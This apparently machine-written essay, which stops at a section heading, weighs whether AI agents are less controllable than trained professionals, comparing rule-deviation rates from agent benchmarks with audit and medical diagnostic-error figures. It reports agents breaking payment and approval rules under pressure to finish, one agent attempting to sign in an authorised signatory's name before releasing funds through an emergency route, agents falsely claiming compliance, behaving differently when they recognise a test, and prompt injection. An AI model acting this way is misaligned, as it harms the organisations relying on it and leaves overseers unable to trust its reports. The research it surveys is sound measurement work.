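# Which human reliability baseline should AI steering be judged against

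## The claim that models are less controllable than professionals

Organisations increasingly let AI agents do work that trained employees used to do. These agents are language models that act through software tools such as email or payment systems. A common objection is that the models are harder to control than the people. The objection compares the failure rate of models with that of people, and the human rate varies widely with the profession, the task and what an observer counts as a failure.

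Suppose a company tells its payments clerk never to release a payment without a second signature. It later connects an AI agent to the same payment system and writes the same rule into the agent's instructions. Both process invoices, and occasionally an invoice arrives with only one signature.

Steering means using instructions, rules, training or correction to get an agent, human or AI, to behave as instructed. The two-signature rule is a form of steering, and so is the reprimand the clerk gets for breaking it. An opportunity is an occasion when a given failure could occur. In the clerk's case, it is a payment that reaches the queue without its second signature. The deviation rate is the share of opportunities on which the agent does not do what a valid instruction or rule requires. If 50 such payments arrive in a year and the clerk releases five, the deviation rate is 10%.

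A human baseline is measured human performance on a task, used as the standard for judging a model. The clerk's 10% could serve as one. The comparison class is the people or procedures the baseline comes from, and their working conditions. It might be this clerk in a quiet week, or all clerks in the industry at the end of the financial year. It might also be the clerk together with the second signatory, since the rule exists so that companies don't depend on one person. Accountants call this segregation of duties. In *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, the institute's head of data analytics recommends the same arrangement for AI agents but warns that companies should not simply copy the way they manage people.

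Auditors already use deviation rates for human work, and they plan for clerks who break a rule some of the time. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees auditors of US public companies, an auditor decides in advance what rate of deviation from a control is tolerable. The suggested rate is 5% or less where the auditor wants to rely heavily on the control, and 10% or more where other tests back it up. In the standard's worked example, a sample of 60 items with no deviations is enough to accept that the true rate is probably below 5%, while two deviations may be too many. A clerk who deviated 5% of the time would get through 60 opportunities without a deviation only about one time in 22 (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046).

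### The argument in four premises

Set out in steps, the claim about models looks like this:

1. Models deviate from valid instructions at rate *m*.
2. Trained professionals deviate from valid instructions at rate *h*.
3. Both rates count the same kind of failure, on comparable tasks, per the same kind of opportunity.
4. *m* is greater than *h*.

Therefore models are less controllable than trained professionals.

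Few people would dispute that *m* is above zero. Some of the evidence is anecdotal. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) describes how agents used by Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, deleted an entire inbox despite an instruction to pause and ask for confirmation first. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) tested 12 models. In the simpler of its two settings, they broke an average of 4.7% of rules from the user and 32.2% of rules in documents.

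People who make the comparison usually assume the human rate rather than measure it. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) describe a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the cash drawer. No worker would do it, but language models fall for the equivalent, called prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an AI system reads so that it will act against its instructions. Schneier and Raghavan conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people". They give no rate for people, though they grant that people are fooled all the time and recall a scammer who phoned fast-food restaurants, posed as a police officer and talked managers into strip-searching employees. Their conclusion is very plausible for crude attacks, but much less obvious for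 the case a payments department worries about, a patient fraudster with a good story.

*Humans are very reliable agents*, a LessWrong post from the GPT-3 era, estimates human reliability from driving. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles, so if a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, there is one fatal failure per ten billion decisions. The death rate comes from records, but the number of decisions is a guess, and assuming ten a mile would make the failure rate ten times as high. The post calls its figures rough but argues that any reasonable method would still leave people far ahead. Commenters replied that most driving decisions are not matters of life and death, because the driver can correct a bad one with the next. The figure is also hard to use as *h* because it counts only deaths, so a driver who breaks the speed limit on every trip but never crashes has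 a perfect record.

Professionals' measured failure rates are not always close to zero. *Governmentwide Purchase Cards* (2008), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, estimated that 15% of federal card purchases above $50 lacked proper authorization, with a 95% confidence interval of 8% to 23%. For purchases above $2,500, the estimate was 35%. Prince George's County, Maryland, provides a closer comparison to the payments clerk, because its manual requires two written signatures on a control sheet and approval before the purchase. *Purchasing Card Program Performance Audit* (2025), from the county's Office of Audits and Investigations, checked 404 purchases. Eighty (20%) lacked the required signatures, and 149 (37%) had approvals dated after the purchase. The auditors chose the purchases by judgment, not at random, so the percentages describe only that sample and can't be generalized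 to the county or to clerks elsewhere.

Researchers even more rarely measure *h* on the same task as *m*. Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt (2026) did so in *HireWatch* for the choice of job-interview questions. In an ordinary setting, 1.20% of the questions that human-resources professionals picked were unlawful. After a memo citing company policy, the rate was 11.63%, and nine of 18 models did worse than the professionals under the same memo. Because one change in working conditions raised the human rate almost tenfold, it is hard to speak of a single human baseline even for one task.

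### Whether the two rates count the same thing

The third premise gets the least attention, and the purchase-card audits show how easily it can fail. Some of GAO's 15% came from cardholders who had not kept sufficient paperwork, and some came from agencies whose policy did not require authorization, so those cardholders broke no authorization rule. Nine years later, GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* (2017) found incomplete approval documents for 22% of small purchases but little evidence of improper or potentially fraudulent buying. The PCAOB standard also recognizes that a payment with no evidence of approval may have been properly approved. Testers can usually read each of an AI agent's actions from a log, so comparing a human rate that includes missing paperwork with a model rate that counts only actions would favor the model.

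Paperwork can also hide deviations, as when a signature is backdated. Some deviations are deliberate. The Maryland auditors examined 13 of 123 suspicious groups of purchases and concluded that in all 13 the cardholder had split a transaction to get around the $5,000 limit, though the program's administrator suggested that some may have been travel bookings for several people. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should consider the cause of a deviation as well as its frequency, and treat an irregularity as more serious than a mistake. Comparing only *m* with *h* leaves out the cause.

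The unit of counting can distort the comparison even more. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test that resembles the clerk's job. An agent processes ten refunds, one of which exceeds the approval limit and has no manager's approval. A violation is a call to the tool that pays out that refund, so the violation rate is per forbidden refund. An auditor who samples completed payments, by contrast, will mostly draw ones that followed the rules.

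The clerk in the earlier example released five of 50 unsigned payments. If the other 950 payments that year had both signatures and were released correctly, a tester who counts errors per unsigned payment would get a rate of 10%, while an auditor who samples from the 955 released payments would find about 0.5%. An AI agent that behaved exactly as the clerk did would look about 19 times worse if its rate came from the test and the clerk's came from the audit.

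The tasks may also differ. In the refund test, the prompt does not state the rule, whereas the clerk heard it from the employer. Readers can judge such differences only if researchers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took the human version of a test, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and how the human test differed from the AI one. A reader would need roughly these facts to check the third premise, and comparisons like the drive-through one include none of them.

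Even if all four premises hold, "less controllable" claims somewhat more than "deviates more often". Steering includes correction, and a single deviation rate does not show whether an agent improves after being corrected. A count of deviations also ignores their size and whatever else changed. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats steering as distance. Models rewrite texts, for example to make them more formal, and the paper measures the gap between the requested and the actual result. It divides this gap into too much or too little of the requested change, and side effects, which are changes nobody requested. The clerk can have side effects too. If the clerk holds back every unsigned payment, and half of the signed ones out of caution, the deviation rate on the two-signature rule is zero, but the clerk is still not doing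 what the employer wanted.

### Five kinds of reliability

People use the word "reliable" for at least five different things, and a good record on one is weak evidence about the rest.

Accuracy is how often a judgment matches the truth, where the truth is known independently. For the clerk, this could mean telling forged invoices from genuine ones. Consistency has two forms, repeatability and reproducibility. Repeatability is how often the same person gives the same answer to the same case on a second occasion. Reproducibility is how often different people give the same answer to the same case, and researchers often report it as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. The deviation rate measures compliance with explicit rules.

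Resistance to deception means staying compliant, or accurate, when someone is trying to deceive the clerk or the AI agent. For example, a caller imitating the finance director's voice might tell the clerk that the second signature is on its way, or an invoice sent to the AI agent might contain hidden text claiming that the company has suspended the rule. The last kind of reliability is avoiding rare disasters, such as sending the company's entire cash reserve to a stranger. Most clerks will never do this in their careers, so a year of observation reveals almost nothing about how likely it is.

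A clerk who has not released an unsigned payment in 20 years has a perfect compliance record. The same clerk may still pay one forged invoice in five, because both signatories were deceived too, and may judge the same doubtful invoice differently in March and June. A colleague who approves everything would be perfectly consistent but useless. If a fraudster forges the second signature, the clerk releases the payment sincerely believing that it follows the rule, so whoever counts deviations has to decide beforehand whether to include such cases.

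In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make some of the same distinctions for AI agents. Their categories are consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability (whether an agent's stated confidence tracks its success) and safety, which includes compliance with constraints. On one of their measures, an agent can be fully consistent without being accurate. They run each task several times and score it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Across 15 models, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. They did not test deliberate attacks, so their results are not evidence about deception. They also left safety out of the overall score because averaging over many harmless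 runs would hide a rare catastrophe.

### Errors of judgment

Diagnostic and forensic error rates measure judgment, not obedience. A doctor who misses a tumour or a forensic examiner who matches a fingerprint to the wrong person has not disobeyed anyone. These rates therefore cannot stand in for *h* in the argument above, and they do not show that professionals are also hard to control.

They still bear on the claim, partly because they show how to measure expert error. An expert can report something that isn't there, such as a match or a disease (a false positive), or miss something that is (a false negative). Suppose the clerk also has to spot forgeries, and 20 of 1,000 invoices are forged.

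| The clerk's decision | Forged invoices | Genuine invoices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds it as forged | 16 | 49 (false positives) | 65 |
| Passes it as genuine | 4 (false negatives) | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The clerk misses 4 of 20 forgeries, a false negative rate of 20%, and wrongly holds 49 of 980 genuine invoices, a false positive rate of 5%. The clerk is therefore right 94.7% of the time. A clerk who passed every invoice unread would be right 98% of the time and catch no forgeries, so a single accuracy figure can be very misleading when the thing to detect is rare. A report could also truthfully give the four misses as either 20% of forgeries or 0.4% of all invoices. If all 1,000 invoices carried two valid signatures, the clerk made 53 errors without breaking any rule.

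For the supervision of AI agents, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) treats an undetected dangerous action as the counterpart of a missed failure, and an unnecessary human override as the counterpart of a false alarm.

These error rates also matter because many AI systems are deployed to replace a person's judgment. A company that buys a system to spot forged invoices wants to know how many forgeries the system will miss and how many honest suppliers will be paid late. The clerk's 20% and 5% are the human baseline for that purchase. If the system can also release payments, the company needs the clerk's deviation rate as well, which it cannot work out from the table.

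## How reliably current models follow instructions

The argument's first premise is that models deviate from valid instructions at some rate *m*. Researchers measured such rates many times in 2025 and 2026 and found values from 0% to about 90%, depending on the model, where the rule appears and whether the agent can finish its task without breaking the rule. None of these tests involved prompt injection, so planted false instructions did not cause the deviations.

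### How far an output misses

To measure steering as a distance, Chang and colleagues place each text at a point in a space with four dimensions: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each dimension runs from 0 to 1, and a fixed formula computes it from the text. Call the original text *z*₀, the text the user wants *z*\* and the model's output *ẑ*. The steering error is the straight-line distance between *z*\* and *ẑ*, and it has two components:

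- Miscalibration is the part of the error that lies along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change.
- Side effects, which the paper calls orthogonality, are the part at right angles to the requested direction, divided by the size of the change the model actually made.

Suppose a text scores 0.4 on both reading difficulty and formality, and the user asks for a difficulty of 0.7 with formality unchanged. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 on both. Difficulty rose by 0.2 instead of the requested 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33. Formality also rose by 0.2. The total change is √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28, so the side-effect score is 0.2/0.28 ≈ 0.71. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.22.

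A side-effect score of 0.71 means that the model moved the text as far in an unrequested direction as in the requested one. On 2,048 rewriting requests, the best median score for a single attempt was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 70B. Larger models came closer to the requested amount of change, but their side effects were nearly as large as those of small models. Llama 3.3 tended to make a text more formal when asked to make it harder, and it did worse when asked to make a text harder but less formal. Telling a model to change nothing else did not solve the problem. It is difficult to know how poor 0.718 is without a score for human editors, who might well also associate difficulty with formality.

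The researchers also trained a small Llama model to reduce its steering error on a simpler, two-dimensional version of the test. Its average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, though side effects remained. Before training, the model had returned the original text unchanged in 13.2% of cases, which avoided side effects but left the task undone. The newest models in the paper include GPT-4.1 and o3-mini, which are old by now.

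*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called SteerEval, which has three levels of instruction specificity. Level 1 gives only what to express, such as autonomy. Level 2 adds how to express it, for example by presenting decisions as one's own. Level 3 requires a particular piece of text, such as the word "self-authored". For a payments clerk, the three levels might be "be careful with payments", "check the approvals first" and "never release a payment without a second signature".

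Xu and colleagues report that control often gets worse at the finer levels, but this is mostly true of activation steering, in which engineers alter the numbers inside a model while it runs. On Gemma 2 9B, one such method scored nearly 3 out of 4 at level 1 and below 0.1 at level 3. Written instructions, which a company would normally give an agent, scored around 3 at every level. They tested only three small models from 2024 and used another AI model to do the grading.

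### The same instruction in ten versions

IFEval is a widely used benchmark of 541 prompts with formatting instructions that a program can check, such as a request for at least 400 words. Recent models score close to the maximum. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 95.9% for GPT-5. The researchers then wrote nine close variants of each prompt. Three reword it, three add a further instruction that doesn't conflict with the original, and three slightly change the task or the constraint, for example from at least 400 words to around 450. GPT-5 scored 78.4% on their measure, reliable@10, which counts a prompt as a success only if the model passes the original and all nine variants.

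If a model passes each prompt with probability *p*, and the outcomes are independent, then it passes all *k* prompts in a group with probability *p*^*k*. For GPT-5 this gives

0.959^10 ≈ 0.658, or 65.8%.

The measured score is about 13 points higher than it would be if failures were independent, so the failures cluster. GPT-5 tends to fail several versions of the same few instructions and pass every version of the rest. The calculation assumes that the variants are as easy as the originals. They are probably a little harder, in which case the expected score under independence would be even lower and the clustering stronger. GPT-3.5 Turbo passed 61.6% of the original prompts, so if its failures were independent, it would pass all ten versions less than 1% of the time. It did so for 27.9% of the groups.

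Clustering makes agents easier to test, because trying a few variants of an instruction will often show whether it is a troublesome one. But it also means that an agent's average score isn't enough to calculate its chance of avoiding failure altogether. GPT-5 failed 4.1% of the original prompts, but 21.6% of the groups contained at least one failure. Rankings also change with the measure. Gemma 3 27B came 17th among 26 open models (those whose weights anyone can download) on the original prompts, but seventh on reliable@10.

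Reliability also depends on how a model is used. Dong and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3 4B, answer each prompt three times and used a program to pick an answer that passed. It then scored higher than the best open model in the study, which had answered only once. A company could use this method only for rules that a program can check.

### Rules that block the task

Unlike a word limit, the two-signature rule sometimes prevents the clerk from getting the payment out. *Unfinished-Bench* tests this kind of conflict in 97 scenarios set in seven invented organizations, with staff directories, internal documents, chat and work tools. In each scenario, the agent receives an ordinary task that it cannot complete without breaking a rule. The people who could approve an exception are away and the agent cannot contact them, so it can comply only by stopping short and reporting back. A program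 then checks whether the agent changed the item that the rule protects.

Each scenario comes in several versions. In one, the rule appears only in an internal document that the task points to. In another, the user states the same rule in the instruction. A control version has no rule, and the agent is allowed to go ahead. The researchers ran the tasks with and without pressure to finish, which consisted of instructions not to leave the task unfinished, followed by up to six automatic reminders if the agent stopped early. Across 12 open models and 13,968 runs, the average violation rates were as follows.

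| | Rule from the user | Same rule in a document |
|---|---|---|
| No pressure to finish | 4.7% | 32.2% |
| Pressure to finish | 8.5% | 43.6% |

Few individual models are close to these averages. Without pressure, six of the models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of tasks, and the other six in 0.5% to 6.2%. With pressure, the rates ranged from 1.0% for GLM 5.3 to 89.7% for gpt-oss-120b. GLM 5.3 took the permitted action in 94.3% of the control tasks, so its low rate was not the result of failing to act. gpt-oss-20b took it in only 63.9%, so some of its apparent obedience was failure to do the work.

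In 98.3% of the document-rule violations under pressure to finish, the agent had seen the rule in a tool's output before it first used a work tool. In 87 of the 98 violations that an AI judge examined, the agent had written the rule down before acting. The agents most often cited the user's goal as their justification. So most of these violations are more like the deliberate split purchases in Maryland than the mistakes of a clerk who never read the manual.

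One run closely matches the case of the payments clerk. Gemma 4 12B had to pay out a research grant that needed two signatures and had one. It tried to sign in the name of an authorized signatory, but the tool rejected the signature. It then stopped and reported that the payment was waiting for a signature. After the second reminder, it released the money through an emergency route, although it had noted that this route was for payments returned by a bank. When the user stated the rule instead, the same model followed it through all six reminders.

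The agents' reports of what they had done were unreliable. Each of the six models with high violation rates disclosed the violation in fewer than half of the runs that the judge examined. Muse Glimmer 30B falsely reported that it had complied in 12 of its 19 cases. A manager who relies on such reports will not know that anything needs correcting.

The test is in one respect harsher than real work, where a clerk could phone the approver or leave the payment until Monday, and where most payments arrive with both signatures. The rates in *Unfinished-Bench* are therefore per blocked task, and a company would need to know how often its agent gets blocked to predict the number of violations per year.

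All 12 models were open and ran in a single software framework. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study by the same team, included one commercial model. On three tasks of the same kind, that model never broke the rule without added pressure to finish, but broke it in 27.1% of 48 runs with pressure. The rate under pressure also depended partly on how a simulated user supervised the agent. Three open models together broke the rule in 65.3% of runs when the user expressed trust and told them to carry on, but in 41.7% when the user kept asking them to justify what they had just done. With the questioning user, the commercial model's rate fell to 2.1%.

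### Rules from earlier in the conversation

An employer does not expect to repeat the two-signature rule with every invoice. In *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent still applies a rule after a long stretch of unrelated conversation. In a typical case, the user asks the agent to clean up an inbox and to get approval before deleting anything. Many turns later, the user asks it to resume the cleaning. In half of the runs, the user also repeats the rule.

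In long conversations, GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 1.0% of runs when the user repeated the rule and in 12.4% when the user did not. In short conversations, the rate was 1.0% with or without the reminder, so it rose only when the conversation was long and the user gave no reminder. The long conversations contained only about 6,000 tokens (word fragments), which is very little for a current model.

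The paper's main measure is the share of matched pairs of runs in which the agent finished safely with the reminder but unsafely without it. This share was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 (95% confidence interval 6.4% to 17.1%) and ranged from 6.8% to 27.8% for six other models. The measure makes weak models look more reliable than they are, because an agent that cannot do the task at all is never counted. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 8.5%, but it finished safely in just 13.0% of runs with the reminder. Among pairs where the agent finished safely with the reminder, Llama finished unsafely without it in about 65%, and GPT-5.5 in about 13%.

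Shen and colleagues also built a safeguard that shows the agent the old rule again and checks each action before it takes effect. With the safeguard, GPT-5.5 had no unsafe completions in the test, and the share of tasks it finished safely rose from 76.3% to 94.0%. Adding a safeguard changes an agent's *m* even though the model stays the same.

Models may stop following prohibitions sooner than requirements. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models a policy file with eight formatting rules at the start of a simulated debugging session. Some rules required something, such as an incident number in every response, and others prohibited something, such as bullet points. Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included the incident number every time. An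 auditor who checked only for the number would have concluded that the agent was still following the policy.

Two of the other three models with data on individual rules showed the same pattern, but Gemma 4 31B did not. Gamage argues that the result should carry over to security rules, because a ban on bullet points has the same structure as a ban on revealing server names. This is untested and may not hold, because developers put far more effort into training models to protect secrets than to avoid bullet points. The models were also asked for a long structured report, which encourages bullet points.

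### Wording and penalties

Agents can become less likely to follow a rule in their standing instructions if the instructions also mention a weak penalty. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had 12 models recommend a supplier of printer toner. A regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. When the instructions stated the regulation as a command and didn't mention fines, ten of the models chose a certified supplier every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, five models still complied every time, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%. The paper compares this to a well-known study of daycare centers, where parents came late more often once there was a fine, apparently because they treated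 it as a price.

Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% across models under the same conditions. These figures can't be converted directly into deviation rates because Okamoto and colleagues count any choice of a certified supplier as compliance, even under a wording that says certification is not mandatory. An agent that picks the cheap supplier under that wording has not broken a valid instruction.

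### Evidence on the strongest closed models

The best evidence on recent closed models, which only their developers can run or inspect in full, comes from customer service. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 555 simulated business tasks. In 165 of these tasks, the agent was forbidden to call a particular tool, use a particular customer identifier or change a particular record. Agents passed every prohibition check in 91.2% of the 2,640 trials of those tasks, and in 66.8% of the trials they also did everything else the task required.

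The remaining 8.8% is hard to interpret as a deviation rate because its denominator is uncertain. Banerjee and colleagues point out that an agent can avoid a forbidden action because it declined to take it, failed to act at all or never had access to the necessary tool. Only the first is obedience. If many of the trials contained no real opportunity to break the rule, the rate per opportunity is higher than 8.8%. But the benchmark counts forbidden calls even when the tool rejected them, so some of the violations had no effect.

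None of these studies tested Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest models on general release at the end of 2026. Dong and colleagues found that newer models usually follow formatting instructions better than older ones from the same developer, and that trend has probably continued. It is much less clear that the newest models are better at leaving a task unfinished when a rule requires it.

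### Evaluation awareness

All of these rates come from tests, and a model may be able to distinguish a test from real use, a capacity called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, the measured failure rate is lower than the rate in deployment. The measured rate could also be too high, since a model that thinks the money is imaginary might be less careful with it. The bias could also differ between models, which would distort comparisons among them and with people.

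Lee and colleagues describe work in which researchers look inside models for a representation of the difference between testing and deployment, then steer the models to act as if people were really using them. Okamoto and colleagues put their purchasing agent in an ordinary-looking workplace chat to make it less likely to suspect a test. This seems sensible, but the model may still have suspected one.

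The human figures from the purchase-card audits do not have quite the same problem, because auditors sampled past purchases and the cardholders could not change their behavior for the audit. Comparing these figures with a model's rate on a test it may have recognized could make the model look better than it is.

### One model, many rates

Several of the studies happen to include Gemma 4 31B, which makes it possible to hold the model fixed and vary everything else.

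| Situation | Deviation rate of Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|
| Formatting prohibitions in a long session (Gamage) | close to 0% |
| Toner purchase, rule given as a command (Okamoto and colleagues) | 0% |
| Same purchase and command, with a small and unlikely fine | 52% |
| Workplace task, rule from the user (*Unfinished-Bench*) | 1.5% |
| Same task, rule in a document | 66.0% |
| Same task, rule in a document, pressure to finish | 80.9% |

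A good record in one test also does not predict a good record in another. In four of the toner settings that Okamoto and colleagues single out, gpt-oss-120b chose a certified supplier at least 96% of the time, but it broke more document rules than any other model in *Unfinished-Bench*.

There is therefore no single value of *m* to use in the argument. For the payments agent, the closest figures are those for unauthorized transactions in *Unfinished-Bench*. The 12 models broke the rule in an average of 0.9% of runs when the user stated it and there was no pressure to finish, and in 35.7% when the rule was in a document and there was pressure. Under the second set of conditions, gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 26 of 28 runs (92.9%) and GLM 5.3 in none.

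## Diagnostic error in medicine

Doctors' error rates are probably the first human figures people think of comparing a model with. They can serve as a baseline for AI systems that diagnose, but they cannot supply *h* because they measure judgment. Published rates range from below 1% to 64%, and much of the spread comes from what the researchers counted and whose cases they examined.

### What counts as a diagnostic error

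The US National Academy of Medicine defines a diagnostic error as a failure to explain a patient's health problem accurately and in time, or to pass the explanation on to the patient. *Diagnostic Errors in Japanese Community Hospitals and Related Factors* (Fujimori, Ohta and Sano, 2023) reports that the World Health Organization uses the same definition. Read literally, the definition covers every wrong or late diagnosis, including those that no doctor could have avoided, as well as correct diagnoses that the doctor forgets to pass on to the patient.

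Researchers who count errors often use a narrower definition, the missed opportunity. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021) counts an error only when there is evidence that someone could have acted differently and reached the correct diagnosis, or reached it sooner. Suppose a man sees his doctor about tiredness and learns six months later that he has bowel cancer. If a blood test at the first visit showed an unexplained iron deficiency and nobody followed it up, the doctor missed an opportunity. If the test was normal and he had no other symptoms, the delay does not count as an error.

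This definition needs cut-offs, which affect the error rate. *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care* (Singh, Meyer and Thomas, 2014) allowed 60 days for following up a warning sign of bowel cancer and seven days for a warning sign of lung cancer, such as an abnormal chest X-ray. It counted later follow-up as an error.

Courts require more than a diagnostic error to find negligence. *Contextual diagnostic framework for evaluating histopathology grey zones*, a proposal for judging disputed tissue diagnoses, proposes finding a breach of duty only where the diagnosis fell outside the range of defensible practice at the time. So a late diagnosis can be a missed opportunity without being negligent.

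### How researchers find errors

The usual way to measure diagnostic error is record review, in which clinicians read a patient's file, including what happened later, and judge whether the diagnosis went wrong. Reviewers can follow a diagnosis across several visits, but they can judge only what somebody wrote down. If a doctor never asked about weight loss, the file may show no sign of an error.

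Reading files is slow, so researchers often search for triggers, which are events that suggest a possible error, such as an unplanned hospital admission within 14 days of a visit to the doctor. Reviewers find more errors per file this way, but they miss errors in patients whose disease developed slowly or who got better anyway. Triggers alone cannot give an overall error rate, a limit that *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers* acknowledges for its own figures.

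An autopsy shows much more reliably what a patient had, but only for patients who died and were chosen for examination. *Changes in rates of autopsy-detected diagnostic errors over time* (Shojania, Burton and McDonald, 2003) reviewed 53 autopsy series. In the median series, 23.5% of autopsies revealed a missed diagnosis that involved the primary cause of death, and 9.0% revealed one that had probably affected the outcome. The first figure ranged from 4.1% to 49.8% across the series. Selection accounts for part of this variation, since doctors are more likely to request an autopsy when a death puzzles them. The review estimated that a US hospital would find major errors in 24.4% of its autopsies if it examined 5% of deaths, but in only 8.4% if it examined all of them.

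Malpractice claims involve errors that hurt someone badly enough to sue. They don't show how many patients the same doctors diagnosed correctly, so they can be used to calculate the share of claims that involve diagnostic errors, but not the chance that a doctor misdiagnoses a patient. Diagnostic errors made up 22% of paid claims for US hospital patients over about 13 years, according to *Evaluation of a Natural Language Processing Approach to Identify Diagnostic Errors*, and 63% of claims against British general practitioners (GPs), according to Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues.

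Researchers can also write the cases themselves, so that the right answer is known in advance and every doctor faces the same problem. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, 1,038 doctors in 19 countries diagnosed written psychiatric cases and matched the reference diagnosis 66% of the time. But a written case leaves out much of the work in which errors arise, including keeping track of test results. In the English GP records that Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues reviewed, 68% of missed opportunities involved the encounter with the patient, such as taking the history or ordering tests, and 48% involved following up and tracking information.

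### Outpatients

The most quoted estimate is that diagnostic errors affect 5.08% of US adults a year, about 12 million people. Singh and colleagues based it mainly on one year of primary care visits, in 2006 and 2007, at two large health systems. They grouped the visits by what happened in the next 14 days, had two reviewers read a sample from each group, and scaled up the results.

| What followed the visit | Visits | Files reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors in all visits |
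|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned hospital admission | 1,086 | 674 | 141 (20.9%) | 227 |
| Unscheduled return visit | 14,777 | 669 | 36 (5.4%) | 795 |
| Neither | 193,810 | 614 | 13 (2.1%) | 4,104 |

The estimates add up to 5,126 errors. Dividing by the 81,483 patients who made the visits gives 6.29%. About 80.5% of US adults see a doctor as outpatients in a given year, so the share of all adults is 0.0629 × 0.805 ≈ 5.06%. Two further studies, on bowel and lung cancer, add 0.02 percentage points, bringing the total to about 5.08%.

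The 5.08% is therefore a share of all adults, including those who saw no doctor that year. The rate is 6.3% among patients and only about 2.4% per visit. Four-fifths of the estimate comes from the 13 errors in the last row, each of which represents about 316 errors that nobody looked for. A 95% confidence interval around 13 in 614 runs from roughly 1.2% to 3.6%, and that uncertainty alone would allow a national figure anywhere from 3.4% to 7.9%. Singh and colleagues think 5% is too low, because files are incomplete and their triggers miss slow diseases. They may well be right, but the sample is too small to rule out a lower figure.

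The error rate in the lung cancer study depends heavily on the denominator. Reviewers found errors in 127 of 587 patients who turned out to have lung cancer, or 21.6%. At that rate, such errors affect 0.013% of all adults each year.

Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues sampled consultations at random from 21 general practices in England, without using triggers. Two trained GPs independently read each file, covering at least three months before the consultation and at least nine months after it, then discussed every case that either had flagged. They agreed on a missed opportunity in 89 of 2,057 consultations (4.3%, 95% confidence interval 3.6% to 5.2%), and judged that 37% of these led to moderate or severe avoidable harm.

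This figure could also reasonably be higher or lower. About half the consultations involved no new diagnosis, perhaps because the patient had come about a known condition. Leaving those out would raise the rate to about 8%. In 40 of the 89 cases, both reviewers rated the missed opportunity as "possible", a grade for cases with little or no documented evidence. Without those 40, the rate would fall to 2.4%.

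### Hospital patients

Error rates are higher per hospital stay than per consultation. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed 347 randomly ordered internal medicine patients at five Swiss hospitals and found at least one error in 52 of them (15%, 95% confidence interval 11.6% to 19.1%). The patients had a median age of 73 and often had several diseases. A stay also involves many more diagnostic decisions than a consultation, and a short delay can count as an error. In one case, doctors treated a red, swollen leg as an ordinary skin infection, then suspected a clot in the lungs when the patient got worse during the night. Surgeons operated the next morning for necrotizing fasciitis, an infection that rapidly destroys tissue.

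Dalal, Plombon and colleagues, in *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients*, put the rate of diagnostic error at 7.2% for general medicine patients at a large Boston hospital, counting only errors that caused harm. By the same measure, the Swiss rate would be 12.4% (43 of 347). Dalal and colleagues note that earlier systematic reviews found harmful diagnostic errors in 0.7% of hospital patients, a figure they consider too low. It may be low partly because general searches for medical harm pick up few diagnostic errors. One such search across 11 hospitals found nearly 1,000 harmful events and attributed only ten to diagnosis.

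The Boston study is especially useful because it applied one method to patients at different levels of risk. It found harmful errors in 28.5% of patients who moved to intensive care, 12.8% of those who died within 90 days, 7.7% of those with other complications and 5.7% of those with none of these. The last figure is rough because it rests on six cases out of 106, but the rate seems to be several times as high among intensive care patients. This is unsurprising, since missed diagnoses are one reason patients need intensive care.

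Studies that sample only bad outcomes find high rates of diagnostic error. *Diagnostic Errors in Hospitalized Adults Who Died or Were Transferred* (Auerbach, Lee and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 2,428 patients at 29 US academic hospitals, all of whom had died or been moved to intensive care, and found errors in 23.0%. Reviewers judged that an error had contributed to 6.6% of the deaths. The 23.0% figure does not apply to hospital patients in general. Jeffrey Schnipper, the study's senior author, warned in Brigham and Women's Hospital's *New Research Identifies High Rates and Common Causes of Diagnostic Errors* (2024) that the study does not give the overall frequency of errors in hospitals.

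### Five difficult cases
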